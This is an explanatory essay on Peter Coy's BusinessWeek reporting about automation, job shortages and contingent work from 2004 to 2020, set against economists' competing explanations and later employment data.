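# Peter Coy's Businessweek coverage of automation and jobs before ChatGPT

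## Peter Coy and the economists' dispute over machines and jobs

Peter Coy is an American journalist who wrote about economics for BusinessWeek, its successor Bloomberg Businessweek, and later The New York Times. Machines and employment were one of his many subjects, and three magazine pieces show how he covered it before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. "The Disposable Worker" (January 2010), written with Michelle Conlin and Moira Herbst, is about contingent work, meaning temporary, freelance or contract jobs that nobody expects to last. "What Happened to Work?" (2013), which he wrote alone, is about the shortage of jobs after the 2007–09 recession. "More Robots, Fewer Jobs" (May 2017), produced with Mira Rojanasakul, is about industrial robots, which are reprogrammable machines that work autonomously and can do several physical tasks.

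According to the profile *Peter Coy* by the New York Financial Writers' Association, Coy spent most of the 1980s at the Associated Press before BusinessWeek hired him in 1989 to edit its telecommunications coverage. He took over technology three years later, then became associate economics editor in 1997 and economics editor in 2001. In 2021 he moved to the Opinion section of The New York Times, where he wrote an economics newsletter (Roush, 2025, *Coy's economics newsletter at NY Times to end next month*). He had spent nearly 32 years at the magazine, according to the author's note under one of his Times columns, which a union newspaper reprinted as *How Labor and robots can co-exist*. His articles on work draw on economists who disagreed about how much machines affected jobs.

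### An old fear and the standard reply

Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that people did before. In his 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren", the British economist John Maynard Keynes gave the fear of it a lasting name, technological unemployment. He meant joblessness that arises because machines replace workers faster than new work appears, and he expected the new work to catch up.

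The whole dispute rests on the fact that the hours of work an economy uses equal its output divided by its productivity, which is output per hour. If productivity rises by 2 percent in a year, hours fall by about 2 percent when output stays the same and do not change when output also rises by 2 percent.

The standard reply to the fear is that output does keep up. When a machine makes something cheaper to produce, customers buy more of it or spend what they save on something else, or the firm's owners and remaining workers earn more and spend that. Supplying the extra purchases takes workers. David Autor, a labor economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gives the example of the car in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015). Cars ruined the trades that served horses, but roadside motels and fast food grew up to serve drivers. Farming employed 41 percent of American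 workers in 1900 and 2 percent in 2000, yet the share of the population with a job (the employment-to-population ratio, which in US figures covers civilians aged 16 and over) rose over the century. Autor calculates that an average American worker in 2015 could have matched the average income of 1915 by working about 17 weeks a year. Few people would choose to do that, and he infers that wants have grown along with productivity.

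The reply describes what has happened in the past, and Autor does not treat it as a law. He writes that nothing in economics guarantees every adult a living, and that the person who loses the old job may not be the one who gets the new one. A construction worker who is skilled with a shovel but cannot drive an excavator should expect lower pay as excavators spread.

### Brynjolfsson and McAfee: a break after 2000

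Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, both at MIT's Sloan School of Management, doubted that the old record was still a good guide. In their book *Race Against the Machine* (2011), and again in interviews for MIT Technology Review's *How Technology Is Destroying Jobs* (2013), they argued that digital technology had been destroying jobs faster than it was creating them. This is technological unemployment in Keynes's sense, and they thought it also helped explain stagnant middle incomes and rising inequality.

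Brynjolfsson's favorite evidence was a chart of US productivity and total employment. The two rose together for decades after the Second World War. From 2000 productivity kept rising while employment sagged, and by 2011 the gap between them was wide. He and his co-author called this the "great decoupling". A second chart showed that median income failed to rise while gross domestic product grew. Bloomberg Businessweek's *It's a Man vs. Machine Recovery* (2012) reported that the country was producing almost a quarter more goods and services than in 1999 with almost the same number of workers, and that business spending on equipment and software had reached a record.

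Their explanation was that computers were improving faster than workers could retrain and companies could reorganize. This now affected clerical work, law, finance and medicine as well as factories. The gains also tended to go to a few people. Someone who writes a program that prepares tax returns may earn a fortune while removing the need for many accountants, and one rich programmer does not spend as those accountants would have. Neither man opposed the technology. Brynjolfsson had spent much of the 1990s looking for evidence that computers raised productivity, and in 2013 he would not say that the link between jobs and growth was permanently broken. He wanted more investment in education and training.

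The chart shows that employment stalled while output per worker rose, but not why. Trade and two financial crises could also have affected employment in those years, and Richard Freeman, a labor economist at Harvard, told MIT Technology Review that "no one really knows" how to separate their effects from technology's. He doubted that machines could have changed enough industries quickly enough to explain the numbers. Autor also doubted that technology could explain so abrupt a change, and he questioned whether productivity had grown robustly, an objection that critics of the automation explanation raised again in 2017.

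Brynjolfsson told McKinsey, the consulting firm, that the lines began to separate in the late 1990s, but the Breakthrough Institute, a California research group, replied in *It's Not About the Machines* that the gap had been open for more than 30 years. If so, the slow drift in the chart began long before the technologies that impressed McAfee, such as Google's driverless car. Lawrence Katz of Harvard, who has studied several centuries of technical change, found no earlier case in which it had cut the number of jobs over a long period. He expected the pattern to hold, but called it "genuinely a question" whether history would be a useful guide this time. That seems about right on the evidence of 2013, when Brynjolfsson and McAfee had a serious hypothesis but only a suggestive chart to support it.

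### Autor: the disappearing middle

Autor agreed that computers were changing work, and not always for the better. He thought they were changing the kinds of jobs available, which he saw as a separate issue from the number of jobs.

Autor calls a task "routine" if it follows rules that a programmer can write down completely, whether or not the work is dull. Examples include simple bookkeeping, sorting and storing records, and repeating one motion on a production line. In his account, firms handed these tasks to machines as computing became cheaper.

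Other tasks are hard to automate, for a reason Autor named in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that people know more than they can tell. A cook can easily break an egg on the edge of a mixing bowl, but could not say exactly how hard to strike it or when to pull the shell apart. If the cook cannot state the rule, a programmer cannot put it into a machine. Autor noted one exception in 2015, machine learning, which does not require a programmer to spell out every step.

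Two kinds of work remained. Managers and professionals do abstract work, which calls for problem-solving, persuasion and expert judgment. Manual work, such as cleaning, serving food or caring for patients at home, needs dexterity and a feel for the situation. Abstract work mostly pays well and manual work mostly pays badly, while routine tasks had been concentrated in middle-paid jobs. Computers therefore tend to produce job polarization, in which high-paid and low-paid work grows while middle-paid work shrinks. Sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs made up 60 percent of US employment in 1979, 49 percent in 2007 and 46 percent in 2012. The share of employment in middle-wage occupations also fell between 1993 and 2010 in all 16 European Union countries for which Autor reproduced figures.

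Machines also complement the people who do the remaining tasks by making those tasks worth more. Autor's best-known illustration, which he took from the economist James Bessen, is the bank teller. The number of cash machines in the United States rose from about 100,000 to 400,000 between 1995 and 2010, yet teller employment rose slightly, from 500,000 in 1980 to around 550,000 in 2010. Each branch needed fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper, so banks opened more of them. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and credit cards. But deregulation also encouraged banks to open branches, and tellers still shrank as a share of all workers. Autor warned against treating the example as typical.

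A steady number of jobs also doesn't mean that workers do well. Manual service jobs need little training, so people who lose office or factory work can crowd into them and hold pay down. Autor reported that such jobs multiplied after 2000 while their wages fell. He thought it foolish to attribute the whole change to any one cause, because the decades after 1980 also brought weaker unions, changes in the minimum wage, more trade and more offshoring (moving work to another country, usually one where pay is lower).

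In the 2015 article, Autor complained that journalists, and even expert commentators, tend to overstate how much machines replace people and ignore how much they complement them.

### Weak demand and policy

A third group considered automation mostly a distraction. They focused on labor demand, meaning how much work employers want to hire people to do at given wages, and on the laws and policies that shape workers' bargaining power. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington research organization close to the labor movement, said "intentional policy decisions" on globalization, collective bargaining, labor standards and the level of unemployment had suppressed jobs and wages. Its researchers accepted that automation had displaced people in particular occupations, but saw no basis for the claim that it had raised unemployment or held down wages overall. Dean Baker, a co-founder of the Center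 for Economic and Policy Research, likewise blamed policy choices such as trade agreements, patent rules and the Federal Reserve's management of interest rates.

This position dates back at least to the 1960s. In 1964, when people worried that productivity might outrun the demand for labor, President Lyndon Johnson appointed a national commission on automation. In a report that Autor quotes, its members concluded that technology helps determine which places, industries and people unemployment hits, but that the number of people out of work and the length of their unemployment depend far more on the general demand for goods and services. "Technology eliminates jobs, not work," they wrote. They still considered the disruption serious enough to recommend a guaranteed minimum income and government jobs for the long-term unemployed.

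The group disagreed with Autor as well as with Brynjolfsson. Lawrence Mishel, Heidi Shierholz and John Schmitt argued in 2013 that low-wage service jobs began to grow in the United States only in the 2000s, too late for polarization to explain the inequality of earlier decades. Autor said their critique was for the most part extremely careful, but he rejected the dating, which he said conflicted with all the comparable work he knew of. He conceded that it was less clear how much the shift between occupations explains about wages.

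Some of this disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Because hours equal output divided by productivity, someone can believe that machines raised productivity and still blame the lost jobs on output that grew too slowly. The two sides differed more over remedies. Brynjolfsson proposed training, which helps most where there is a skills mismatch, meaning that job seekers lack the skills employers want. If employers want too few workers, training mainly changes who gets the jobs, and the remedy is more spending or lower interest rates. The institute's flat denial of any overall effect seems to go beyond the evidence, given Freeman's view that nobody could yet separate the causes.

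### The dispute in the magazine and in Coy's reporting

Several Businessweek writers covered this argument. The 2012 piece on the "man vs. machine" recovery, as excerpted by the Benton Institute, contrasted Brynjolfsson's warning about the speed and scale of change with the view of James Hamilton of the University of California at San Diego that machines replacing people was nothing new. Sam Grobart's *Robot Workers: Coexistence Is Possible* was calmer. He quoted Brynjolfsson on the mismatch between the pace of technology and people's ability to adapt, then described a Massachusetts warehouse where 64 robots moved goods and 330 people folded, packed and shipped them. The company's chief executive said robots were bad at picking a particular item out of a mixed bin, which is an example of Polanyi's paradox.

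No magazine article by Coy that quotes Brynjolfsson has been found, and the evidence of a link to Autor is only slightly stronger. A short Businessweek article of April 2016, *Trump and Sanders Have a Point About Trade With China*, presents research by Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson on American workers who lost their jobs to Chinese imports. The copy in the American Journal of Transportation has no byline, so it is not clear that Coy wrote it. Coy (2022) did interview Autor, but for a New York Times column about unions and robots.

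Daron Acemoglu, also of MIT, is the economist whom Coy is known to have quoted on automation in the magazine. MIT News names Coy as the reporter of *To Protect Good Jobs, End Tax Breaks for Job-Killing Technology* (2020), which he based on an interview with Acemoglu and a paper by Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo. They estimated that the United States taxed capital, including equipment and software, at around 5 percent and labor at around 25 percent. A company may therefore buy a machine that is barely better than the worker it replaces. They called such machines "so-so" technologies and gave supermarket checkout kiosks as an example.

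The idea exposes a weakness in the standard reply, which relies on savings from machines to create new work. A kiosk that replaces a cashier but saves the store very little leaves little extra money for anyone to spend. Acemoglu's first step would be to tax capital and labor at about the same rate. Coy attributed the figures and the proposal to the economists, but he wrote in his own voice that the tax code "practically forces" companies toward machinery and software that kill jobs.

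That was late in Coy's time at Businessweek. In May 2013, a month before MIT Technology Review published its account of Brynjolfsson's charts, Coy wrote an essay on why so few Americans were working. He quoted neither Brynjolfsson nor Autor.

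## Skills, weak demand or machines: explaining the shortage of jobs

BusinessWeek had also tried to explain a shortage of jobs nine years earlier. The US recession of 2001 was short and output soon grew again, but employment kept falling well into 2003, a pattern economists call a jobless recovery. The Economic Policy Institute told Congress in 2004 that after 27 months of recovery the country still had 2.4 million fewer jobs than at the March 2001 peak. Many politicians blamed offshoring.

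### BusinessWeek's estimates of March 2004

BusinessWeek's March 2004 feature mostly blamed the shortage of jobs on productivity and fear, according to a summary in *The jobless recovery*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Firms could fill their orders with the staff they had, and terrorism, corporate scandals and the technology crash made them wary of hiring more. *What's Behind the Jobless Recovery?*, a Labor Notes article for union activists, cites BusinessWeek's estimates that offshoring had eliminated about 300,000 jobs in three years and that each percentage point of productivity growth let companies do without about 1.3 million jobs. Coy was the magazine's economics editor at the time, but neither account names him, so there is no basis for attributing the estimates to him.

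The figure of 1.3 million is 1 percent of the roughly 130 million payroll jobs the United States had. Employers could do without that many jobs if productivity rose by 1 percent and output stayed the same. Labor Notes multiplied the figure by productivity growth of "almost two percent since 2001" to account for nearly all of the 2.5 million jobs lost.

That match is a coincidence. Charles Schultze's *Offshoring, Import Competition, and the Jobless Recovery* (2004), a report for the Brookings Institution, found that productivity rose by 4.1 percent a year in the three years to the end of 2003. That compounds to almost 13 percent, which at 1.3 million jobs a point would have eliminated more than 16 million jobs. But output also rose by almost 8 percent, so total hours fell by only 4.5 percent. BusinessWeek's rule of thumb leaves out output growth, which the standard reply to fears of technological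 unemployment relies on. Autor and Salomons's *Does Productivity Growth Threaten Employment?* (2017) found that employment usually rose along with productivity in international data for 1970 to 2007.

In a more useful comparison, Schultze calculated that if productivity had kept growing at 2.6 percent a year, its pace in the late 1990s, the same output would have required about 4.5 percent more hours and some 2 million more jobs. He called the exercise "admittedly mechanical", since output would also have changed, but it makes the sudden jump in productivity a strong candidate for the main cause.

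The evidence on offshoring was weaker, though every estimate of the jobs lost to it was small. Employers blamed imports or relocation abroad for only 4 percent of the large layoffs they reported in 2002 and 2003. Schultze estimated from trade data that moving business, professional and technical services abroad had eliminated between 155,000 and 215,000 jobs in three years. He conceded that the official data might miss a good deal, because Indian records showed far more computer work for American clients. Goldman Sachs's estimate, reported in Brookings' *Offshoring Service Jobs*, was about half a million layoffs over three years, which would still be only a fifth of the jobs lost.

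BusinessWeek's Aaron Bernstein worried more about offshoring's effect on pay than about job losses. His article "One Giant Global Labor Pool?", which the blog post *Why your daughters should be roofers -- not architects* (2004) quotes at length, includes a comparison by the Harvard economist Robert Lawrence. In 2002 alone, 32.1 million American jobs disappeared and 31.7 million new ones appeared, so the few hundred thousand jobs sent abroad were a small part of the total. But if an Indian programmer writes equally good code for a fraction of the salary, American programmers may have to accept less even if few of their jobs move.

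Productivity growth is also a poor measure of automation. Labor Notes attributed the growth partly to employers who made people work faster and combined several jobs into one. But BusinessWeek's James Cooper and Kathleen Madigan gave reasons for firms to prefer machines in a column of April 5, 2004, which the blog In Search of Ignorance (2004) copied. Equipment was getting cheaper and interest rates were very low, while the cost of employee benefits had risen 6.5 percent in a year. They also tested whether productivity helped predict hiring. A forecast based on unemployment insurance claims and the share of people in the labor force was about 180,000 new jobs a month in early 2004. Adding the productivity trend lowered the forecast to about 100,000. Employers actually added 97,000 jobs in January and 21,000 in February, so productivity improved the forecast without fully explaining the shortfall.

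### Levy and Murnane: work that follows rules

BusinessWeek counted offshoring and productivity separately, but the two may be hard to separate. *The computer ate my job*, a May 2004 Harvard Gazette article, reported on a lecture in which Frank Levy of MIT and Richard Murnane of Harvard explained why. Like Autor, with whom they worked, they thought computers were best at tasks that follow explicit rules. An airport kiosk can issue a boarding pass because the job consists of simple questions, such as whether the passenger has a seat and wants the aisle or the window. Levy added that a job whose rules someone can "more or less" write down is also easy to hand to a worker in another country. Levy and Murnane therefore argued in *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands*, a paper for a 2005 conference, that the two forces threaten similar occupations and reinforce each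 other.

Levy and Murnane did not expect jobs to run out. *The New Division of Labor* (2004) opens with a 1964 memorandum in which a committee that included the chemist Linus Pauling warned President Johnson that computers would soon cause mass unemployment. Forty years later, Murnane thought there would be enough jobs, though very different ones, and Levy said that the jobs already lost to automation, like those lost to China, would not come back. They proposed teaching people to solve unfamiliar problems and to communicate well. In August 2013, three months after Coy's essay, they still wrote in *How Computers Are Transforming American Jobs* that the challenge was education, not mass unemployment.

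Coy's remarks from between the two slumps suggest that machines were not the public's main worry. In August 2007, four months before the next recession began, he talked to the radio program Marketplace about "The Future of Work", a BusinessWeek double issue that included a poll. Asked what scared them most, respondents chose China and Wall Street far more often than any other answer, including "my computer", according to Marketplace's *Workplace outlook* (2007). The poll was lighthearted, and Coy said the magazine had found "a lot of optimism".

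### "What Happened to Work?"

By May 9, 2013, when Coy published his essay, the optimism had gone. He begins in Jackson Heights, Queens, New York, with three people who, by his account, did not lose jobs to machines: a bill collector who has trouble paying his own bills, a limousine driver who works or waits for fares at least 12 hours a day, and a homeless 24-year-old trying to make a living in computing.

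He then notes that the national unemployment rate had just reached its lowest level in four years, yet the employment-to-population ratio was only 58.6 percent in April, lower than at the worst point of the recession. Both could be true because the unemployment rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so it falls when they give up looking.

Coy sorts the explanations into supply, meaning workers and their skills, and demand. At the end of March, employers had 3.8 million open jobs, while more than 11 million people were looking for work. So many unfilled jobs could point to a skills mismatch, which would be a supply problem. But even if employers had filled every opening, more than 7 million people would still have been out of work. Coy doesn't make this calculation, but it supports the demand explanation.

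Education clearly helped individuals. Unemployment was 3.9 percent among college graduates and 11.6 percent among people who had not finished high school. Coy cites *The Race Between Education and Technology*, in which Katz and his Harvard colleague Claudia Goldin argued that the United States thrived when it led the world in high school graduation and stagnated as other countries caught up. He also cites Brink Lindsey of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, who thought that a more complex working world had divided those who could master it from those who could not. Economists call the underlying idea skill-biased technical change: new technology increases employers' demand for educated workers and reduces it for uneducated ones. Technology therefore appears early in the essay, but in this account it raises the skills people need for a job, and enough schooling solves the problem.

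Coy was suspicious of that conclusion. He warned that talk of workers' deficiencies could turn into blaming the victim, and his main evidence was a new study by three Canadian economists.

### Beaudry, Green and Sand: graduates in simpler jobs

In *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks* (2013), Paul Beaudry, David Green and Benjamin Sand examined US employment from 1979 to 2011, including how much thinking college graduates' jobs required. By Coy's account, the average amount rose until 2000 and then fell fairly steadily. His summary, that jobs no longer needed "more smarts" than in the recent past, is a little too broad, since this result concerns graduates.

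The study suggests another explanation for the low unemployment rate among graduates. If there are too few demanding jobs, graduates take simpler ones, and the people who would have held those jobs take even simpler ones or stop working. Each graduate is still better off for having the degree, but sending more people to college might not raise the total number of jobs.

Beaudry and colleagues explained the reversal by changing one assumption in the usual model of skill-biased technical change. They treated cognitive work as something that builds up a stock. A company that adopts computers needs a lot of analytical work at first, to design systems and reorganize around them, and much less once the systems are running. Demand for skilled people can then fall while the technology stays in use. On this view, computers contributed to the weak job market after 2000 because the boom in building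 these systems ended, not because machines could do graduates' work.

Coy wrote that leading labor economists would scrutinize the study that June, and that many would have to rethink the role of education if it held up. The study appeared in the *Journal of Labor Economics* in January 2016, and the index EconPapers lists 234 citations, which indicate attention more than agreement. In the published version, Beaudry and colleagues (2016) say the effects began before the 2008 financial crisis and became more obvious once the jobs created by the housing bubble disappeared. Levy and Murnane wrote in 2013 that jobs solving unstructured problems were multiplying. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because Levy and Murnane were describing the whole workforce since 1960, while Beaudry and colleagues were describing a shift among graduates after 2000.

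### The case for weak demand

Those who blamed weak demand thought the skills mismatch was small and would pass. Coy cites an estimate by two International Monetary Fund economists that the mismatch accounted for only 0.5 percentage point of the US unemployment rate. In *Has the Great Recession Raised U.S. Structural Unemployment?*, Marcello Estevão and Evridiki Tsounta (2011) compared the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1991 to 2008. After allowing for the business cycle, they found that unemployment was linked to both skill mismatches and the state of the housing market. Housing matters because people who cannot sell a home find it hard to move for a job.

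The IMF gave a larger figure for all such structural factors together, about 1.5 percentage points, or a quarter of the rise in unemployment during the recession, which leaves three-quarters to the slump itself. Edward Lazear of Stanford University and James Spletzer of the US Census Bureau also found that the patterns in unemployment fit an unusually severe recession, not a lasting change in the labor market. *Mismatch Shocks and Unemployment During the Great Recession* (2015) puts the effect of poorer matching between workers and jobs at around 1.3 points, but poor matching can have many causes besides skills.

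Janet Yellen, then vice chair of the Federal Reserve, had said that the mismatch argument "constantly resurfaces whenever unemployment rises". In Coy's account, she and the chairman, Ben Bernanke, valued education but thought it could not help job seekers while the economy ran too slowly to create jobs. Running the economy at full capacity would have added about $950 billion a year to gross domestic product. Coy blamed Congress for holding the economy back with the tax increases of January 2013 and the automatic spending cuts of March.

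### Where automation comes in

Coy waits until after all this to write that "offshoring and automation loom large". On offshoring, he reports that accounting services costing $70,000 a year in Northern Virginia cost about $23,000 in India. On automation, he quotes Gary Burnison, head of the recruitment firm Korn/Ferry, who said the country had a "Jetsons economy", after the cartoon about a family with a robot maid. Burnison was well placed to see whom companies hired, but his remark is weak evidence for Coy's claim about automation, and Coy cites no figures or economists to support it.

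In September 2013, Miller and Atkinson's *Are Robots Taking Our Jobs, or Making Them?* dismissed the robot explanation as "completely wrong". Productivity had surged during the jobless recovery of the early 2000s but was now growing slowly, so it was much harder to blame for the shortage of jobs in 2013 than in 2004. CEPR's *The Looming Threat of Automation* (2016) treats the slow growth of the previous ten years as a sign that machines were not replacing people rapidly.

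Automation also fits awkwardly into Coy's two categories. A machine that replaces a bookkeeper reduces demand for bookkeepers, but it also leaves the bookkeeper with the wrong skills, which looks like a supply problem. Coy concluded that the trouble was "both" weak supply and weak demand, but his remedies leaned toward demand, and none was meant to slow automation. He wanted the government to repair infrastructure while interest rates were low and to spend more on youth jobs programs. He also relayed a proposal by Jeff Madrick of the Roosevelt Institute that employers should pay workers enough to buy what is for sale.

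### Employment after 2013

These explanations can be tested against official US figures for the next seven years. Unemployment fell to about 3.5 percent by the start of 2020. The employment-to-population ratio recovered less, rising from 58.6 percent to about 61, still below the roughly 63 percent of 2007. On its own, that gap might suggest that machines or the recession had permanently shut some people out of work.

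Much of the gap reflects aging, because the large generation born after the Second World War was reaching retirement in these years. If 80 percent of people in mid-career and 20 percent of people past retirement age have jobs, a shift of 5 percent of the population from the younger group to the older one lowers the overall ratio by 3 points, even though people of any given age are as likely to work as before. Among people aged 25 to 54, few of whom are students or retired, the share with a job rose from about 76 percent in 2013 to just over 80 percent in early 2020, roughly what it had been before the recession.

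That is hard to reconcile with the idea that by 2013 machines had permanently removed the need for millions of workers, or that millions lacked the skills to be worth hiring. Employers hired them as the economy grew, without a large increase in schooling. Yellen and Bernanke's explanation fits the evidence best, though a mismatch that faded with time, as Estevão and Tsounta expected, would have produced a similar record. Coy's answer of "both" probably gave too much weight to supply. His complaint at the start of the essay, that some explanations of unemployment came close to excuses for doing nothing about it, was better founded.

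## Automation and the bargaining power of workers

Employers can hire millions of people and still pay them badly or drop them at short notice. Coy reported on that side of the problem three years before his essay, in "The Disposable Worker", BusinessWeek's cover story of January 2010. He wrote it with Conlin and Herbst, and nothing indicates who contributed which parts, so its claims belong to all three.

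The job market was terrible at the time, with unemployment close to 10 percent. That month the Bureau of Labor Statistics surveyed people who had recently lost jobs they had held for at least three years. Only 49 percent had found new work, down from 67 percent two years earlier and the lowest share since the series began in 1984.

### Twenty-five cents a minute

The story opens with Tammy DePew Smith, a single mother in Ormond Beach, Florida, who answered calls in her bedroom for LiveOps, a California company that supplied call-center workers to firms such as Kodak and Pizza Hut. LiveOps paid her 25 cents a minute, or $15 an hour, but only for the time she spent on the phone.

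LiveOps paid Smith $15 an hour, but only for the time she spent on calls. In the shift the reporters describe, from 6:40 to 7:40 a.m., she grossed $15, so she must have talked for the whole hour. Had she spent half of it waiting, she would have made $7.50, just above the federal minimum wage of $7.25. With fewer than 29 minutes of calls, she would have earned less than the minimum, and the law would not have protected her because it covers employees and she was an independent contractor. She also had no health insurance, paid sick days or unemployment insurance. Smith called LiveOps "a lifesaver", and she had had more or less steady work there since October 2006.

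Unlike an ordinary call center, LiveOps did not pay Smith for quiet periods. Peter Cappelli of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School told the reporters that many employers were similarly turning fixed costs into variable ones, first with benefits and then with jobs, so that "all the risks are pushed on to employees". No machine had replaced Smith, so her case is a better example of weak bargaining power than of automation.

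### Five trends and a forecast

The reporters mainly argued that the recession had sped up trends that were already weakening workers. They named offshoring, automation, the decline of unions, new management techniques and regulatory changes.

Several different factors can affect a worker's bargaining power. An employer who can buy a machine or hire in India has less reason to agree when a worker asks for more. A worker without a union has to ask alone. Cappelli's "just-in-time" management lets the employer stop paying workers as soon as demand drops. On regulation, the reporters mentioned that the George W. Bush administration had made it easier to deny overtime pay to people who earned as little as $23,600 a year. In a deep recession, the employer also has many other applicants.

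On this account, automation can hurt workers without causing technological unemployment. The threat of a machine may be enough to hold down pay, even if the employer never buys it.

The forecast for the next five to ten years was "more of the same": tiny raises, worse conditions and little security, with more freelance and temporary jobs all the way up to senior executives. Some economists expected it would take years for workers to regain any bargaining power. The reporters also thought employers would continue to "offshore and automate jobs out of existence" after the recession, since those that didn't would lose out to competitors that did.

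They supported that last prediction with evidence about offshoring. IBM had 71 percent of its workforce outside the United States at the end of 2008, though this is less striking than it looks because IBM also earned 65 percent of its revenue abroad. In 2009 it cut its US employment by about 10,000 people, or 8 percent. More broadly, they cited an estimate by the Princeton economist Alan Blinder that 22 to 29 percent of US jobs would be offshorable within two decades.

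Ryan Chittum, a former Wall Street Journal reporter who reviewed business journalism for the Columbia Journalism Review, praised the story in *BW Focuses on the Temp Economy* (2010). He conceded that readers had seen articles about temporary work for years, but thought the problem was getting worse and called the piece "good labor coverage". He emphasized trade, introducing the passage about offshoring and automating jobs as evidence that free trade had opened up a nearly limitless supply of competing labor. He accepted the story's diagnosis but did not discuss automation separately or test the forecasts.

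### What Blinder's estimate means

In *How Many US Jobs Might be Offshorable?*, Blinder (2009) calls a job offshorable if someone abroad could do it with little loss of quality. He ranked 817 occupations by whether the work has to happen at a particular place in the United States and whether it requires face-to-face contact. Data entry scored 100, the maximum, while surgeons and taxi drivers were safe because they have to be with the patient or passenger. Blinder admitted that the ranking was largely subjective. He estimated that 22 to 29 percent of US jobs were offshorable, depending on how strictly he drew the line between offshorable and safe jobs.

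An offshorable job may never move. Foreign pay has to be low enough to make up for the difficulty of moving and managing the work, and some employers will still prefer to have staff nearby. Blinder pointed to manufacturing, where almost every job was offshorable and employers had been moving jobs abroad for decades, yet nearly 10 percent of American workers still worked in the sector. He expected only a fraction of the jobs in his estimate to leave, and he expected them to leave gradually.

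But if the threat of offshoring alone weakens workers, offshorable jobs should pay less than similar jobs that are safe. Blinder and Alan Krueger, also of Princeton, looked for this in a telephone survey in the summer of 2008. They reported in *Alternative measures of offshorability* that about a quarter of jobs were offshorable, but that offshorability had no systematic effect on wages or on the chance of a layoff. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute had told BusinessWeek that former factory workers compete for jobs such as landscaping, which could explain the result. Offshoring may lower pay in safe occupations too, and a comparison between the two kinds of job would miss that. This explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the effect of the threat on pay is very hard to measure.

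The survey also gives a reason to treat offshoring and automation separately. Levy and Murnane had argued that both threaten work that follows rules, but Blinder and Krueger were surprised to find that routine work was no more offshorable than other work. Editing and statistical analysis, for example, take a lot of judgment, but an editor or statistician can work from anywhere.

Adam Ozimek, an economist at the freelancing website Upwork, later checked whether the exposed jobs had disappeared. In *Overboard on Offshore Fears* (2019), he compared Blinder's scores with employment growth in 414 occupations over about a decade and found no relationship. The occupations with high scores had seen the largest increase in Americans working from home. Upwork makes its money from remote work, so it had an interest in this conclusion. An occupation can also grow in the United States even while some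 of its jobs go abroad. Still, large losses should have shown up in the comparison.

### Did work become more temporary?

At first the forecast of more temporary work looked right. Temps accounted for 80 percent of the 50,000 private-sector jobs that US employers added in November 2010, and for more than a quarter of those added that year. The blog post *Increase in Temp Help* (2010), which quotes these figures, argued that the rise was cyclical. Firms unsure whether a recovery will last often hire temps before committing to permanent staff. But in 2013, three-quarters of the 37 economists in an Associated Press survey considered the growth of temporary and contract work a long-standing trend, according to MPR News' *Temporary jobs becoming a permanent fixture in US* (2013). ProPublica's *The Expendables* reported at about the same time that more than one in 20 blue-collar workers was a temp.

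Nobody could be sure, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics had lacked the money to repeat its survey of such work since 2005. Lawrence Katz and Krueger ran their own version in late 2015, counting people whose main job was as an independent contractor or freelancer, an on-call worker, an agency temp, or an employee of a firm that contracts out its staff. *The Rise and Nature of Alternative Work Arrangements in the United States* (Katz and Krueger 2019) put the share of workers in these jobs at 10.7 percent in 2005 and "possibly as high as" 15.8 percent in 2015. An increase that large would have strongly supported BusinessWeek.

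Then the bureau got funding for a new survey in 2017, which found a share of only 10.1 percent. Katz and Krueger (2019) re-examined their own figures in *Understanding Trends in Alternative Work Arrangements in the United States*. Their sample of about 2,200 people came from an internet panel in which 13 percent held more than one job, compared with 5 percent in the official monthly survey. Correcting for that alone cut the 2015 figure to 13.7 percent. The job market had also been weaker in 2015 than in 2017, and about half the answers in the official survey came from another member of the household, who might not know about freelance work. After allowing for all this, they reduced their estimate of the rise from 5 percentage points to 1 or 2.

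The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements Summary* (2024) contains the latest results, for July 2023. The bureau measures contingent work separately from the four alternative arrangements.

| Percent of workers, main job | 2005 | 2017 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contingent | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Independent contractors | 7.4 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| On-call workers | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
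| Temporary agency workers | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Contract-firm workers | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| All four arrangements | 10.7 | 10.1 | 10.2 |

Hardly anything changed over 18 years, and the share of agency temps fell. BusinessWeek's forecast was wrong about people's main jobs but more accurate about side jobs. Katz and Krueger noted that tax returns reporting self-employment income rose from 12.9 percent of employment in 2000 to 16.6 percent in 2016, mostly because more people earned small amounts on top of other income.

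The bureau planned another survey for July 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Proposed Revision of Information Collection*. Yosif (2026), in *American Staffing Association chief economist*, argued that the future of work is temporary and said that temporary help had added more jobs that year than all but one of over 300 industries. Yosif speaks for the staffing industry, and the experience of 2010 is a reason not to infer a trend from one year of temp hiring.

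These surveys don't capture everything that worried the reporters. Smith would count as an independent contractor, but probably not as a contingent worker, since her work had been steady for three years. In 2023, 80 percent of independent contractors preferred their arrangement. Among contingent workers, 45 percent wanted a permanent job and 41 percent preferred what they had. Full-time contingent workers earned 74 percent as much as other full-time workers, partly because they tended to be younger and in different occupations. Twenty percent of contingent workers got health insurance from their employer, compared with 51 percent of other workers.

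### Pay after 2010

The prediction about pay was right for roughly the first half of the ten years. Average hourly earnings in the private sector rose by about 2 percent a year in the early 2010s, but inflation offset most of that. In 2018 and 2019 they rose by 3 percent or slightly more, while prices rose by about 2 percent. Pay grew faster than average for the lowest-paid workers, partly because many states raised their minimum wages.

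Automation and offshoring had continued, and unions were still losing ground. The main change was that unemployment had fallen below 4 percent, so employers had to compete for staff. This suggests that the recession caused much of the workers' weakness the reporters saw in 2010, and that the lasting trends caused less of it than they thought.

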